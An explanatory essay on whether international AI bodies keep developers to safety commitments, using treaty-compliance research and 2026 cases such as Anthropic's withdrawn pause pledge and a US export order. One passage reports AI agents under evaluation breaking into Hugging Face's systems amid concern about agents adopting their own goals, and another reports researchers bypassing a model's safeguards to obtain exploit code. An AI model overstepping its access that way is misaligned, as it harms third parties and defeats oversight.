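# Whether International AI Bodies Keep Developers to Their Safety Commitments

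## What the international bodies are, and how companies take part

Multilateral AI bodies are organisations, forums and standing processes that several governments have set up to deal with artificial intelligence. They include a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023, a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7, a network of government testing institutes, and a scientific panel and an annual forum at the United Nations. None of these can order a company to change how it builds or releases a model.

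Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sign pledges at the summits, file reports and send executives to meetings. Many have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, secure, release or withhold their models. The open question is whether taking part in the international bodies leads developers to adopt safety practices they otherwise wouldn't, and to keep those practices once they become burdensome.

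### What each body does

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for new AI institutions into seven functions, including building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating policy and enforcing standards. The bodies governments have built so far do the first few of these jobs. No AI body has the inspectors or penalties that enforcement would need. The European Union differs because it makes law, and its AI Act binds companies directly.

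The summits aim to build political agreement. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Each produces texts to sign, and states and companies sign different ones. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Outside this series, the UN and Barbados co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, as WAM reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

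The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting scheme through which developers describe how they apply the code. G7 leaders have given the process uneven support. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that an update to the scheme came out in May 2026, but the leaders left the process out of their texts at Évian the following month.

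Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed a network of these institutes. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the Government of Canada, committed them to technical alignment in their research, testing and guidance. In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the UK would coordinate it. The new name drops the word "safety", as the summits' titles had already done, but the members still work on how to measure what advanced models can do. They use the network to exchange methods, while any access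 to a developer's models is arranged between that developer and a national institute.

In a 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It limited both bodies to non-military matters.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research. The General Assembly asked for it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to that used by the UN's climate science panel. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in their first report, in July 2026, saying that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work.

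The Panel can still embarrass a developer. Its members may publish shorter thematic briefs, and the first, in September 2026, covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate cause was neglect of basic cybersecurity, and raised a more serious concern about training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals. The Panel thus published a finding about a named company within about two months of the incident, but the finding placed no duty on OpenAI.

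The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days. The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 UN member states were entitled to a seat. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, CADE counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, research and elsewhere. The formal product is a summary written by the two co-chairs. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that, in these submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The next session is in New York in May 2027, where the co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after that.

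Two other developments in 2026 bear on how far this international system could grow. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative tentatively based in Shanghai. On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first briefing devoted to safety risks from the most advanced models. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose binding obligations on states. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation recounts in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, meaning it has legal authority over their headquarters and main operations.

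### Members, signatories and guests

The members of nearly all these bodies are states. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) uses the classic definition of multilateralism, the coordination of relations among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. He followed AI forums up to mid-2025 and found that companies and civil society groups visibly took part, but states kept the decisive say in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out. The texts are mostly soft law, meaning written norms without legal force.

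A company therefore takes part in such a body through looser ties than membership. It may sign a pledge that governments have drawn up or hosted, report on its own practices, as under the Hiroshima scheme, or give a safety institute access to a model. Its executives may also attend meetings. At Évian, G7 leaders had a working lunch with technology executives, after France had invited the heads or representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce. Unlike attending a lunch, signing a pledge creates a promise that outsiders can later compare with the company's conduct.

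Company staff may also serve as advisers. The UN's list of *Panel Members* includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Members serve as individuals, so their seats do not commit their employers to anything. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues, writing for Tech Policy Press in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), complained that neither the report nor the Panel's organising documents settle how the Panel secures its independence from industry or states. The General Assembly required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and capped members from any one employer at two, but it did not specify what should happen after a member discloses a conflict.

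The clearest exception to state-only membership is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, which describes itself as the only UN agency with company members. It has 194 member states and over 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. A company that joins as a "Sector Member" can take a full part in study groups, the specialist committees that draft technical standards, including by submitting proposals, speaking and supplying the chair. At treaty-making conferences, where the legal stakes are higher, the same company is an observer and cannot submit proposals or join the debate, according to the ITU's *Participation* page. Companies may also only observe on the ITU's Council. None of these rights depends on how a company tests or releases its AI models.

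In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, as co-chairs. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives such as Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. This is an unusually high rank for companies in a UN-backed body, but the commission is advisory. In the *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, the ITU gives the commission's purpose as finding practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability, and lists no obligations for the companies whose executives take part. At their first meeting, the commissioners chose as their priority bridging the divide facing the 2.2 billion people still offline.

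Governments decide how long companies keep their seats on international bodies. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, cites an estimate that 56 percent of international organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 percent did two decades later. She argues that this growth has not displaced states, because they can narrow the access again. At the World Health Organization, for example, developing countries led a push for rules on dealings with private actors after the Gates Foundation had become the organisation's second-largest funder. Her argument concerns power inside international organisations, and a state that can remove a company from a committee may still have no influence on what the company does in its own laboratory.

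Bodies that companies run themselves are separate from the multilateral bodies that governments create, although the same companies take part in both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, also includes research institutes and civil society groups. If a developer adopts a practice through one of these groups, that is evidence of cooperation within the industry. It is evidence of a multilateral body's influence only if that body prompted the cooperation.

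### Safety frameworks and pause pledges

Much of the evidence on companies concerns their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each company that signed the commitments at Seoul agreed to publish one. According to the UK government's press release on the commitments, a framework should cover how the company measures risks, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company will do to stay below that level.

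The main part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a set response. A standard example is the ability to help build biological or chemical weapons, which governments at Seoul singled out when they agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at giving a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its protection against theft and its filters on dangerous requests before release.

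A pause pledge is the part of a framework in which the developer promises to stop developing or releasing a model if such measures cannot reduce the risks enough. The Seoul signatories made a strong form of this pledge, promising to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances. A company that holds back a release loses sales, and one that halts development can also fall behind its competitors. The pledge leaves much to each company's judgement, since signatories were to define their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" including home governments "as appropriate".

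### Three tests of a body's influence

Adoption means taking on a safety commitment for the first time, and maintenance means keeping it, in the text and in practice, after it has become a burden. A developer can easily do the first without the second. It gives up little by publishing a framework while its models are still far below every threshold. Keeping the commitment gets harder later, perhaps when a model has reached a threshold, the safeguards are unfinished and a rival is about to release a product. The company can then delay the model, rewrite the framework, or leave the wording alone and apply it loosely.

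A claim that an international body changed a developer's conduct has to pass three tests:

- Did the company adopt the practice?
- Did it keep the practice under cost?
- Would it have done the same without the body?

Adoption is the easiest to check because frameworks are public and dated, but publishing a framework is only part of adoption. A company that promises to test for weapons-related abilities has adopted that practice only when it runs the tests.

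Whether companies maintain their commitments is harder to observe. A pledge that no model has yet triggered is untested, so years without a violation may be little evidence that a company would keep it. When a pledge does conflict with a company's interests, most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed-door discussion in July 2026 at which specialists said that outsiders can see little of the leading developers' risk mitigation beyond their published frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model and its tests).

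The last test requires comparing what companies did with what they would have done otherwise. Cautious companies may be more likely to sign, so signatories could look better than non-signatories even if signing had no effect, which is known as a selection effect. Under the Seoul terms, for example, companies were to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". If a developer had a framework before the summit, signing did not produce it, although a company may also publish early because it knows that a summit is coming. Domestic laws, customers, employees and competitors can all push companies in the same direction as an international body.

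Better evidence would be a change that closely follows a body's request, a difference between similar companies inside and outside the body, or internal company records linking a decision to it. Daugirdas observes that in global governance generally, the presence of private actors is easier to demonstrate than their impact. The influence of international bodies on companies is similarly hard to demonstrate, especially in AI, where there are few developers. Only sixteen companies initially signed at Seoul, but the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories by February 2025, which leaves few comparable developers outside the group.

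## Why states keep international commitments

No authority above states makes them keep their promises, yet they appear to comply with most treaties. International relations scholars have several explanations, and hopes for international AI bodies draw on them. For example, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) proposes explaining the emerging rules on AI with the field's existing theories about power, interests, ideas and non-state actors. The explanations below come from studies of states, and some of them fail for companies.

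Nobody knows how often states comply overall. The legal scholar Louis Henkin claimed that almost all nations meet almost all their international obligations almost all of the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) reply that nobody has supplied evidence for this, and that it is hard to see what evidence could. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They consider the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it suits them, just as unprovable. That claim comes from realism, which explains states' behavior by their power and self-interest. According to *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), realism dominated the field after the Second World War and pushed research on compliance to the margins.

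### Reciprocity and reputation

In an account closely associated with the political scientist Robert Keohane, states comply out of self-interest. Suppose two countries would both gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain most by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries dealt with each other only once, both would cheat. But because they trade year after year, a country that cheats now can expect its partner to stop cooperating later. An international body helps by setting clear rules and spreading information about who has broken them.

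The threat works only if the later loss outweighs the immediate gain. Let *c* be a country's yearly benefit when both comply, *d* its benefit in a year when it cheats and the other still complies, and *n* its benefit when neither complies. If the partner punishes cheating by withdrawing cooperation for *T* years, complying pays when

*d* − *c* ≤ (*c* − *n*)(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ)

Here *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. With the invented values *c* = 3, *d* = 5, *n* = 1 and *δ* = 0.95, cheating brings an extra 2 at once. One year of punishment takes away 1.9, slightly too little to deter cheating, while two years take away about 3.7, which is enough. If the government cares so little about the future that *δ* is below 0.5, even permanent punishment is too weak.

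A government that breaks an agreement may damage its reputation, and governments other than the injured partner may no longer want to sign new agreements with it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argues that a formal treaty makes a breach more damaging because it ties a single policy to the general principle that treaties must be kept. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have provoked a limited American response, but building the same system in breach of the treaty would have endangered all cooperation between the two countries.

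States face a similar problem with AI. Tallberg and colleagues warn that countries with less regulation might gain a competitive edge, which could lower standards everywhere, so all countries could benefit from common rules. Each country would still be tempted to relax its own rules.

Chayes and Chayes report that Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt. There may be so few cases because governments rarely consider breaking their word, or because they rarely promise anything that later becomes inconvenient.

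### Help with capacity and interpretation

Chayes and Chayes argue that states usually intend to comply. Reconsidering every obligation would take scarce time, so officials follow the existing rule. Governments also choose which treaties to join and negotiate the terms to suit their interests. Finally, officials feel obliged to obey the law, as most people do. Chayes and Chayes present this tendency to comply as a useful working assumption and do not claim to have proved it.

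On this view, most apparent breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat:

- **Ambiguity.** Treaty language often leaves room for honest disagreement. The main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration imposed no quota, and Japanese steel producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the agreement.
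- **Lack of capacity.** Some governments lack the money, staff or expertise to do what they promised. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met the duty to report their annual consumption.
- **Time.** Large social and economic changes take years, so a snapshot taken soon after signing can make a country look worse than it is.

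A government's capacity matters especially when a treaty is meant to change private conduct. A government may promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, but power stations and drivers produce the emissions, so the government must pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them. Even rich countries can fail at this. Inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite those countries' export controls. An AI treaty would also depend on governments to pass and enforce domestic rules, since a small number of companies build the most advanced models.

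International bodies can address the causes of noncompliance by settling disputes over what a treaty means, giving technical and financial help, and making each country's conduct visible to the others. For the Montreal Protocol, a group of experts found that most of the countries failing to report were developing countries that could not do so without technical assistance. The protocol was also the first treaty in which the parties agreed to give developing countries significant help with the added costs of complying.

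The design of a rule can also make compliance easier to check. From 1954, governments tried to reduce oil pollution by limiting the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea. Tightening these limits achieved little because nobody could easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water never mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive, but shipping authorities could see whether a tanker had them, and compliance came close to 100 percent.

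When a country keeps breaking a rule, Chayes and Chayes expect persuasion to be the main way of bringing it back into compliance. Other governments demand an explanation, examine it and reject the weak parts until the country must either comply or openly defy the rule. Their main example is a large radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The missile defence treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, and this one was about 700 kilometres inland. Soviet officials first said that it tracked objects in space. After years of argument they admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, which counts against the simple model in which cheating triggers retaliation. But it did make progress on later arms agreements depend on resolving the radar dispute, so the Soviet Union faced pressure as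 well as persuasion.

Japan was also under pressure when it accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989. The head of its Environment Agency said the country wanted to avoid isolation, but the United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan risked losing its chance to host the treaty's next conference. It is hard to explain these cases by persuasion alone.

### Courts and voters at home

A treaty can also help people inside a country put pressure on their own government. A government may ratify a treaty to please foreign partners or a domestic group, and in the United States and many other countries the treaty then becomes part of national law. Citizens can cite it in court, and opposition parties and campaigners can accuse the government of breaking its promise. The government risks losing a lawsuit or an election, even if no foreign state would punish it. Beth Simmons developed this account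 for human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Xinyuan Dai has also studied how domestic groups enforce agreements that have no formal enforcement provisions.

Legislatures can play this role too. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, so it proposed a new reading of the 1972 treaty that would have allowed full testing. Congress insisted on the traditional reading. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each planned test, and the administration maintained that it had kept within the old limits. But it wrote the detailed rules itself and kept them classified, so outsiders could not check the claim.

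Human rights agreements have sometimes had a delayed effect. Some governments joined them without seriously intending to obey them. Chayes and Chayes nevertheless credit the agreements with helping to set off the revolutions against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe in the 1980s by lending legitimacy to the opposition. One of these agreements, the Helsinki Final Act, was not legally binding.

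This account depends on domestic institutions being able and willing to hold the government to its commitments. A US appeals court ruled in 1972 that Congress may repudiate a treaty and that the other branches of government cannot stop it. Voters also need to care about the subject and know that the government has broken a commitment, which is less likely when the commitment is technical and officials carry it out in private.

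### Why high compliance may mean little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply and that enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. If a school district cut orchestra rehearsals and its orchestras made no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, the rehearsals might have been useless, or the orchestras might have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they may avoid those they would be tempted to break.

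The missing measure is the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a shallow treaty, states gain little from cheating, so they comply under a mild threat or none at all. As a treaty becomes deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of complying.

They illustrate this with a model of two countries whose tariffs would stand at 100 percent without an agreement. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts require longer punishment, and beyond a cut of about 37 percent, even the threat of permanent punishment fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a discount factor (*δ*) of 0.95. The model doesn't require a central authority to impose the punishment, which could come from other states or domestic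 law.

The history of arms control offers some support for the idea that states comply more readily with limits that require little change. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze launchers for land-based long-range missiles roughly where they already stood. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with such limits is weak evidence that either side would have accepted a painful cut. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set ambitious limits on warships, and its members broke them repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. Ambiguous wording and limited ability to comply cannot explain deliberate violations like these.

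In trade agreements, enforcement grew stronger as commitments grew deeper. Under the GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s lowered trade barriers much further and made rulings and permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the larger cuts without protection against cheating. The timing fits their claim but doesn't prove that the cuts would have failed without stronger enforcement.

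The Montreal Protocol is harder to classify. Downs and colleagues note that most of the reductions came before countries ratified it, and cite economists who concluded that it recorded cuts polluters were already willing to make. Chayes and Chayes see a process that deepened over time. An initial agreement in 1985 contained no firm duties, the protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000. The dispute is about what countries would have done without the agreements, which nobody observed. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War are also awkward for their argument, because they made deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what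 would have happened without them.

### The selection effect in numbers

A related problem arises when researchers compare members of an agreement with non-members. In an invented example, 50 of 100 states are cautious and follow a certain rule 90 percent of the time, whether or not they belong to the agreement. The other 50 follow it 30 percent of the time. Eighty percent of the cautious states join, but only 20 percent of the others do.

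| | Cautious states | Other states | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 states at 90% | 10 states at 30% | 78% |
| Non-members | 10 states at 90% | 40 states at 30% | 42% |

Members' compliance rate is 36 percentage points higher than non-members', but joining did not cause the gap. It exists only because cautious states make up 80 percent of members and 20 percent of non-members. A researcher who knew which states were cautious could compare cautious members with cautious non-members and would find no difference in compliance, but caution is hard to observe in practice.

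A selection effect can also exist alongside real influence. If joining raised compliance by five points in both groups, members would comply at 83 percent and the gap would be 41 points, but only five of those points would come from joining. Political scientists have tried to separate influence from selection by studying a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty.

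### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting, and a country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. This makes Article VIII a good test of whether a promise by itself affects what countries do.

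Simmons argued in 2000 that a government that accepts the article would damage its reputation with investors by restricting payments, so it tries harder to keep them free. She found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to impose restrictions, after accounting for measured differences such as economic growth and the use of IMF credit.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) re-examined the same data, which covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. Much of the change came before signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they did. IMF staff first pressed countries to remove restrictions and usually urged them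 to sign only afterwards, which helps explain the drop. Even long before signing, future signatories were less likely to have restrictions than countries that never signed.

These patterns suggested that an unmeasured factor, such as a government's commitment to open markets, led countries both to sign and to comply. To account for it, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether signatories impose restrictions, and one for whether non-signatories do. Among signatories, she found a strong correlation between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of imposing restrictions. Once she allowed for this correlation, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without them. From the second year on, the effect was close to zero.

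She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries. Becoming a signatory takes effort, which deters governments that don't expect to comply, so investors can learn something from a signature even if it doesn't bind anyone. Her result is consistent with the IMF having influenced countries by pressuring them before they signed.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that treaties can screen and constrain at once. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise has reason to prepare before making it, so the fall in restrictions before signature might be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because countries imposed restrictions more often in later years than in the year they signed. If they had been protecting a reputation, she argued, they would have continued to avoid restrictions.

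Simmons and Hopkins also challenged von Stein's statistics. Her equation for signing included a marker for years after a country had signed, which predicts signing perfectly, and models of this type cannot give reliable estimates when a variable does that. They then changed her other choices one at a time and found that much of the difference from the 2000 result came from how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. With von Stein's way of handling time, the original model gave an effect of 12.4 points for countries one year past their last restriction, almost the same as the 12.9 points from her selection model. This weakens her claim that selection explains the difference. It also makes the original figure of 27 points look fragile, since one reasonable change cut it by more than half.

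Simmons and Hopkins therefore tried another method, matching. For 66 countries that signed during the period, they looked for similar countries that did not sign but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They also matched on signs of a government's commitment to open markets, such as GATT membership. They found matches for 42 to 47 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

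That result is evidence that signing can constrain a government, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. It also left out many of the countries that had changed most before signing. Among the matched signatories in one of the datasets, the share with restrictions had fallen only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent before they signed. The estimate therefore applies mainly to signatories like these, many of which still had restrictions when they signed. It covers only a single year after signature, so it is weak evidence of whether a promise holds for a decade.

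Neither method would work well for AI developers, because there are too few of them. Von Stein recommends that researchers who study individual cases look at a state's conduct after signing and well before it, and find out why the state signed.

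## How AI companies differ from states

The accounts of why states keep their promises depend on assumptions about what a state is. A state will probably still exist in fifty years. It answers to its citizens and courts, it is itself a party to the treaties it signs, and no government has authority over it. A developer fits none of these descriptions well. These differences make a company harder to hold to a promise than a state in some ways and easier in others.

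### Companies that fail or change hands

The threat of lost cooperation restrains a government because it will have to deal with the same countries year after year. The state continues when a government falls, and its treaties normally bind the next government. A company, however, can go bankrupt, and it then has no reputation to protect.

Adapting the earlier tariff calculation shows how much a company's risk of failure matters. If *s* is the chance that a company survives another year, the weight it puts on next year's benefits falls from *δ* to *δs*. Suppose that an agreement is worth 3 a year while it holds and 1 a year after it collapses, and that breaking it now brings an extra 10, perhaps because an early release captures a market. With *δ* at 0.95, a state that ends cooperation for good loses 2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 38, so it complies. For a company with a 15 percent chance of failing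 each year, *δs* is about 0.81 and the loss is only about 8.4, which is less than the 10 it gains by breaking its promise. These numbers are invented, and the problem is smaller for a developer inside a large, profitable corporation than for a young company that depends on one product.

Unlike the prospect of failure, the prospect of a takeover gives a company's owners a reason to protect its reputation, because a buyer will pay less if it is damaged. After the sale, the company's contracts and debts remain in force, but a public pledge is usually neither a contract nor a debt, so the new owner can drop it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 (Axios, *New global order*, 2026), so any voluntary promise DeepMind had made the year before would then have depended on Google's management.

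A company can also drop a commitment without changing owners. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, as Sofi (2026) describes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, and its existing leadership made that decision. Its ownership may change as well. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the company announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing, which would make its managers answerable to public shareholders too. An international body could guard against such changes by asking parent companies to sign pledges and by requiring a company to renew or publicly withdraw its pledge whenever someone else takes control.

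### Owners and customers in place of voters

People who want a government to keep a treaty can sue it or vote against it. A company's managers answer to its board and owners. Lenders can also refuse to fund the company, and customers can leave. All these groups can punish a broken safety promise, but they have a financial reason to do so only if the breach threatens the company's income or their own interests. A person harmed by an unsafe model may be neither a shareholder nor a customer, and has no vote in the company.

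A powerful customer may want a company to abandon a safety limit. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which officials generally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Daugirdas recounts that a Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic did not get to "make the rules". Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. News Anyway reports that a federal judge paused it in one case, while an appeals court denied the company a stay in the other. Anthropic kept its limits under heavy pressure, but it had set them itself, so the episode is not evidence that international bodies influence developers.

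### No legal standing in a treaty

A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. If a company does something the treaty forbids, the other members can complain to its government, but they usually have no legal claim against the company. A long argument with another party to the same treaty led the Soviet Union to remove its radar at Krasnoyarsk, but a developer that is not a party to a treaty does not have to explain its conduct to the members.

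The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans these weapons, has 193 member states. It published a report on AI in March 2026 and is concerned that tools for planning chemical synthesis and predicting toxicity could make harmful chemicals easier to design. Developers test their models for related dangers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for specialists in chemical threats. But as Sofi points out, the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its test results or consult the organisation before a release.

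Courts offer little help. For several decades, people used the Alien Tort Statute, a US law, to sue in American courts over violations of international law. Then the Supreme Court held that the statute is presumed not to apply to conduct abroad. Daugirdas says the decision effectively ended international human rights litigation in the United States. Enforcing an AI treaty against a developer in court will therefore probably require a national law that turns the treaty's terms into duties for companies.

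A treaty carried out through national law has an advantage over voluntary pledges because a government can bind every developer in its territory, including those that would never have signed a pledge. The selection effect remains, though, since cautious governments may be the ones that ratify the treaty.

### The US order of June 2026

An AI developer's home government can overrule it, whereas no government has authority over a state. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest products.

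On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work on software security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company as saying that the US government had approved the launch.

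Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

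The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

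The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that every model it tested, including several less capable ones, could write the same code.

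Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

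In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". This gives the home state a way to punish a developer for letting a commitment lapse, which multilateral AI bodies lack. But Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders will have trouble judging whether Anthropic keeps them.

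### How far the home state's power reaches

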